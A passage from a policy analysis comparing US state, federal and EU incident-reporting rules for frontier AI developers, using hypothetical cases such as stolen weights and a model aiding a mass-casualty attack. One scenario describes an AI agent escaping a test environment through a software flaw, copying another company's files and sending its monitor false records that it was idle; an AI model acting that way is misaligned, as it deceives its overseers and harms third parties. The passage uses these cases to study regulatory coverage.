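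The FRONTIER Act has almost the same clause without the words about injury, so the developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. State attorneys general who had opted in would also see the report. The EU's Code gives the developer five days to tell the AI Office, although the developer could dispute whether a harmless theft counts as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. Under the laws now in force, the AI Office could therefore learn within a week that someone had stolen a San Francisco company's model, while California officials might never find out.

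Under AB 1, the theft could still go unreported in California unless the bill also rewrites the clause on weights. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes the bill as extending reporting to "recent loss-of-control incidents", and a person copying a file is not one.

The theft of the model does not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, even if the model cost $2 billion to build, because the definition requires an incident in which a model does something, such as evading control, and here the model did nothing. The act counts intangible property, so the loss might otherwise seem to exceed the $1 billion threshold. The argument from property loss would be stronger if the model had copied itself to an outside server, but the developer would still have its own copy and might struggle to show that it had lost any property.

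None of the six regimes guarantees that the public hears about the theft. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could include telling customers that its weights were secure. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban would not cover a misleading press release.

### An agent escapes a test and enters another company

During a test of programming ability, an AI agent gets out of the test environment through a software flaw, reaches the internet and copies files from a logistics company. Nobody is injured. The case resembles the Hugging Face incident, but the facts are simpler.

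The three state laws cover loss of control only when it causes "death or bodily injury". If no one was hurt, the remaining clause that could apply covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That clause probably does not apply if the agent only exploited the flaw. It might apply if the agent also sent the monitoring system false records indicating that it was idle, as long as the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

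The logistics company's losses are the same in both versions, but whether the break-in is reported to California depends on what the agent did to its developer's records.

The other regimes do not depend on the false records. "Loss of control" is enough under the FRONTIER Act, and the Code covers cyberattacks, although lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act applies to research models that a company never meant to sell. AB 1 would cover incidents like those of summer 2026, which this one closely resembles.

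Suppose staff discover the escape at 9 a.m. on a Monday and immediately understand what has happened. AB 1 would require a report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the FRONTIER Act by 9 a.m. on Thursday. New York and Illinois would have the same Thursday deadline if the deception clause applied. The developer would have to report to the AI Office by Saturday. It would have until the Tuesday 15 days after the discovery to report to Cal OES, again only if the clause applied.

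All of these reports go to governments. The logistics company might have to discover the intrusion on its own, and the public would learn of it only if one of the two companies chose to disclose it.

### A model contributes to an attack that kills 60 people

Sixty deaths meet the threshold of "more than 50 people" in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. But the model must also have contributed in one of the listed ways, so whether the event qualifies depends on the kind of attack.

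| How the model contributed | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave a terrorist group expert help to make a nerve agent | Report due | Report due if the help was not publicly available | Report due |
| It wrote the code for a cyberattack on hospitals, with a gang directing each step | No report due | Report probably due | Report due |
| It helped a group plan a bombing with ordinary explosives | No report due | No report due | Report due |

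The state laws do not cover the hospital attack because the gang supervised it, and they cover a cyberattack only if there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The FRONTIER Act's list of weapons adds "cyber weapon" to those in the state laws. The bill does not define the term, but the gang's code probably qualifies. Neither list includes ordinary explosives.

If a report is due, California's SB 53 allows 15 days, while New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. If the group still had nerve agent and might use it, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would require a warning within 24 hours.

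The Code requires a death to be reported within ten days if the model led to it, even indirectly. The cyberattack also falls under the five-day rule, or the two-day rule if it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the nerve agent had killed 45 people and injured nobody else, the European deadline would be the same, but no report would be due under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act.

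AB 1 would set the threshold at one death or serious injury, so 45 deaths would meet it, and a report would be due within 24 hours. But the bombing might fall outside the law if the Legislature keeps SB 53's list of what the model must have done.

A developer might also argue that the nerve-agent attack was not foreseeable. The American definitions cover harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and such a risk must be "foreseeable and material". If the developer had tested the model and found no dangerous ability, it could claim that no catastrophic risk had existed. A court would probably reject this claim if competent tests would have found the ability. Still, the definition is odd in that a developer could cite its own mistaken assessment as a reason not to report 60 deaths.

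The developer would also have to find out that its model was involved. Police might find the conversations on a suspect's laptop months later, and the developer would have no logs of its own if the attackers had downloaded the weights. The public would know about the attack but might not learn of the model's role until a trial. Cal OES's annual report is anonymised, but readers could probably guess the case from the figure of 60 deaths.

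### Public documents and private incidents

Only the release guarantees the public a document about the model's risks. For the other events, coverage under the enacted American laws depends mostly on whether someone was hurt and, if so, whether the model caused the harm in a listed way. Coverage under the EU's Code and the FRONTIER Act depends more on the kind of event, so it also includes thefts and escapes that hurt nobody.

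CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. The invented events support that conclusion from a regulator's point of view, but California's publication rules are more useful to an ordinary reader.

### One compliance programme for every market

A company could meet most of the paperwork requirements by following the strictest rule everywhere. One framework could cover California's ten subjects in the detail New York requires and include the EU's measurable risk tiers. A team that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet all the ordinary deadlines, though it would still have to send the AI Office updates and a final report.

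Using the widest definition of an incident under every law is harder. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. If the developer voluntarily told Cal OES about the stolen weights, a journalist could argue that the exemption did not apply, because the theft was not a critical safety incident. The developer would therefore have a reason to report the theft to the EU but not to California.

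Safeguards are easier to standardise than reports. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will use them worldwide instead of paying to customise the model for each market. Filters are an exception, because a company can switch them on or off by country.

The company would need several outside checks. A single auditor could probably do both the Illinois and federal audits if it followed the broader Illinois list. But the federal verifier would need a licence, the Code's evaluators test the model itself, and under AB 1 California would choose who does the check. A very useful model could also pass the federal verifier's weighing of benefits against risks and still be in a risk tier that the company had promised Europe it would not accept.

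Most of these differences add work without forcing a company to break one law to obey another, but export controls could create a true conflict. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. If a similar order covered a model already on sale in Europe, and the AI Office demanded access to test it, the developer might have to disobey either the order or the AI Office. Even if the developer withdrew the model from Europe, it might still have to answer a demand about past sales.

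Companies also cannot be sure which state duties will last. KPMG (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face federal challenges or pre-emption, and that it is unclear whether the option to follow federal rules instead would reduce that risk. It is still sensible to build the programme around the strictest rule, because dropping an unnecessary report is easier than creating a reporting system in a hurry.

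### Who falls inside one regime and outside another

The regimes differ more for companies that are less rich or less advanced than the invented developer. In the table, "full" means the duties of a large developer in the United States, or of a provider of a model with systemic risk in Europe. "Light" means the duties of a smaller frontier developer. The table assumes that each company sells in every market and that the AI Office rejects any request for an exception.

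| Developer | Three state laws | EU | FRONTIER Act | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a 3 × 10^26 model, no revenue and $2 billion a year in frontier research | Light | Full | Light | Full |
| The same start-up after three years of earning $100 million a year | Light | Full | Full, but no licensed verifier | Full |
| Retailer with $50 billion in annual revenue and one 1.2 × 10^26 model, spending $60 million a year on AI | Full | Full | Light | Light |
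| Laboratory with a 3 × 10^25 model, $200 million in revenue and $150 million a year in frontier research | None | Full | None | Full |

The start-up in the top row may have the most dangerous model in the table, but only the EU and AB 1 would impose the full duties on it.

Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada had not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by the end of July 2026. If so, neither would have been a frontier developer under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, but a model above 10^25 operations could bring either company under the EU's systemic-risk rules or AB 1.

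The laws also differ in how quickly a company's status changes. If a frontier developer's revenue jumped from nothing to $900 million during 2028, it would become a large developer under SB 53 in January 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test would apply to the previous 36 months at the start of every month, so the company could qualify a few weeks after its total revenue passed $50 million, if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework.

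An organization that adapts someone else's model will usually not be covered. Suppose a university downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^23 of its own. SB 53 counts the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", so the university is not a frontier developer. That is reasonable for a small change, but the university could also remove the model's safeguards with very little compute. EU rules would usually not cover the university either.

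A model built only to design proteins could fall outside SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute it used. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only models "designed for generality of output". If such a model helped someone make a pathogen, none of the three would require its developer to report it.

### Beyond the United States

Schwab and colleagues' survey suggests that few governments outside the United States would hear about these events from the developer. As of 30 July 2026, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

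Only 22% of those provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five have more than one in each. These figures count provisions but do not measure how well they are enforced, so a country with one strong law could look weaker than a country with several vague ones.

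Where governments require incident reports, they mostly rely on older rules that apply to businesses using AI rather than to the companies that build the models. If the escaped agent had entered a foreign bank, the bank might have had to report the intrusion to its financial regulator, while the developer had to report nothing to that country. The regulator would then have learned about the damage without learning about the test that went wrong.

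Some countries are trying to regulate the developers directly. Schwab and colleagues say that the duties Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for AI providers are among the most demanding in the survey, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.
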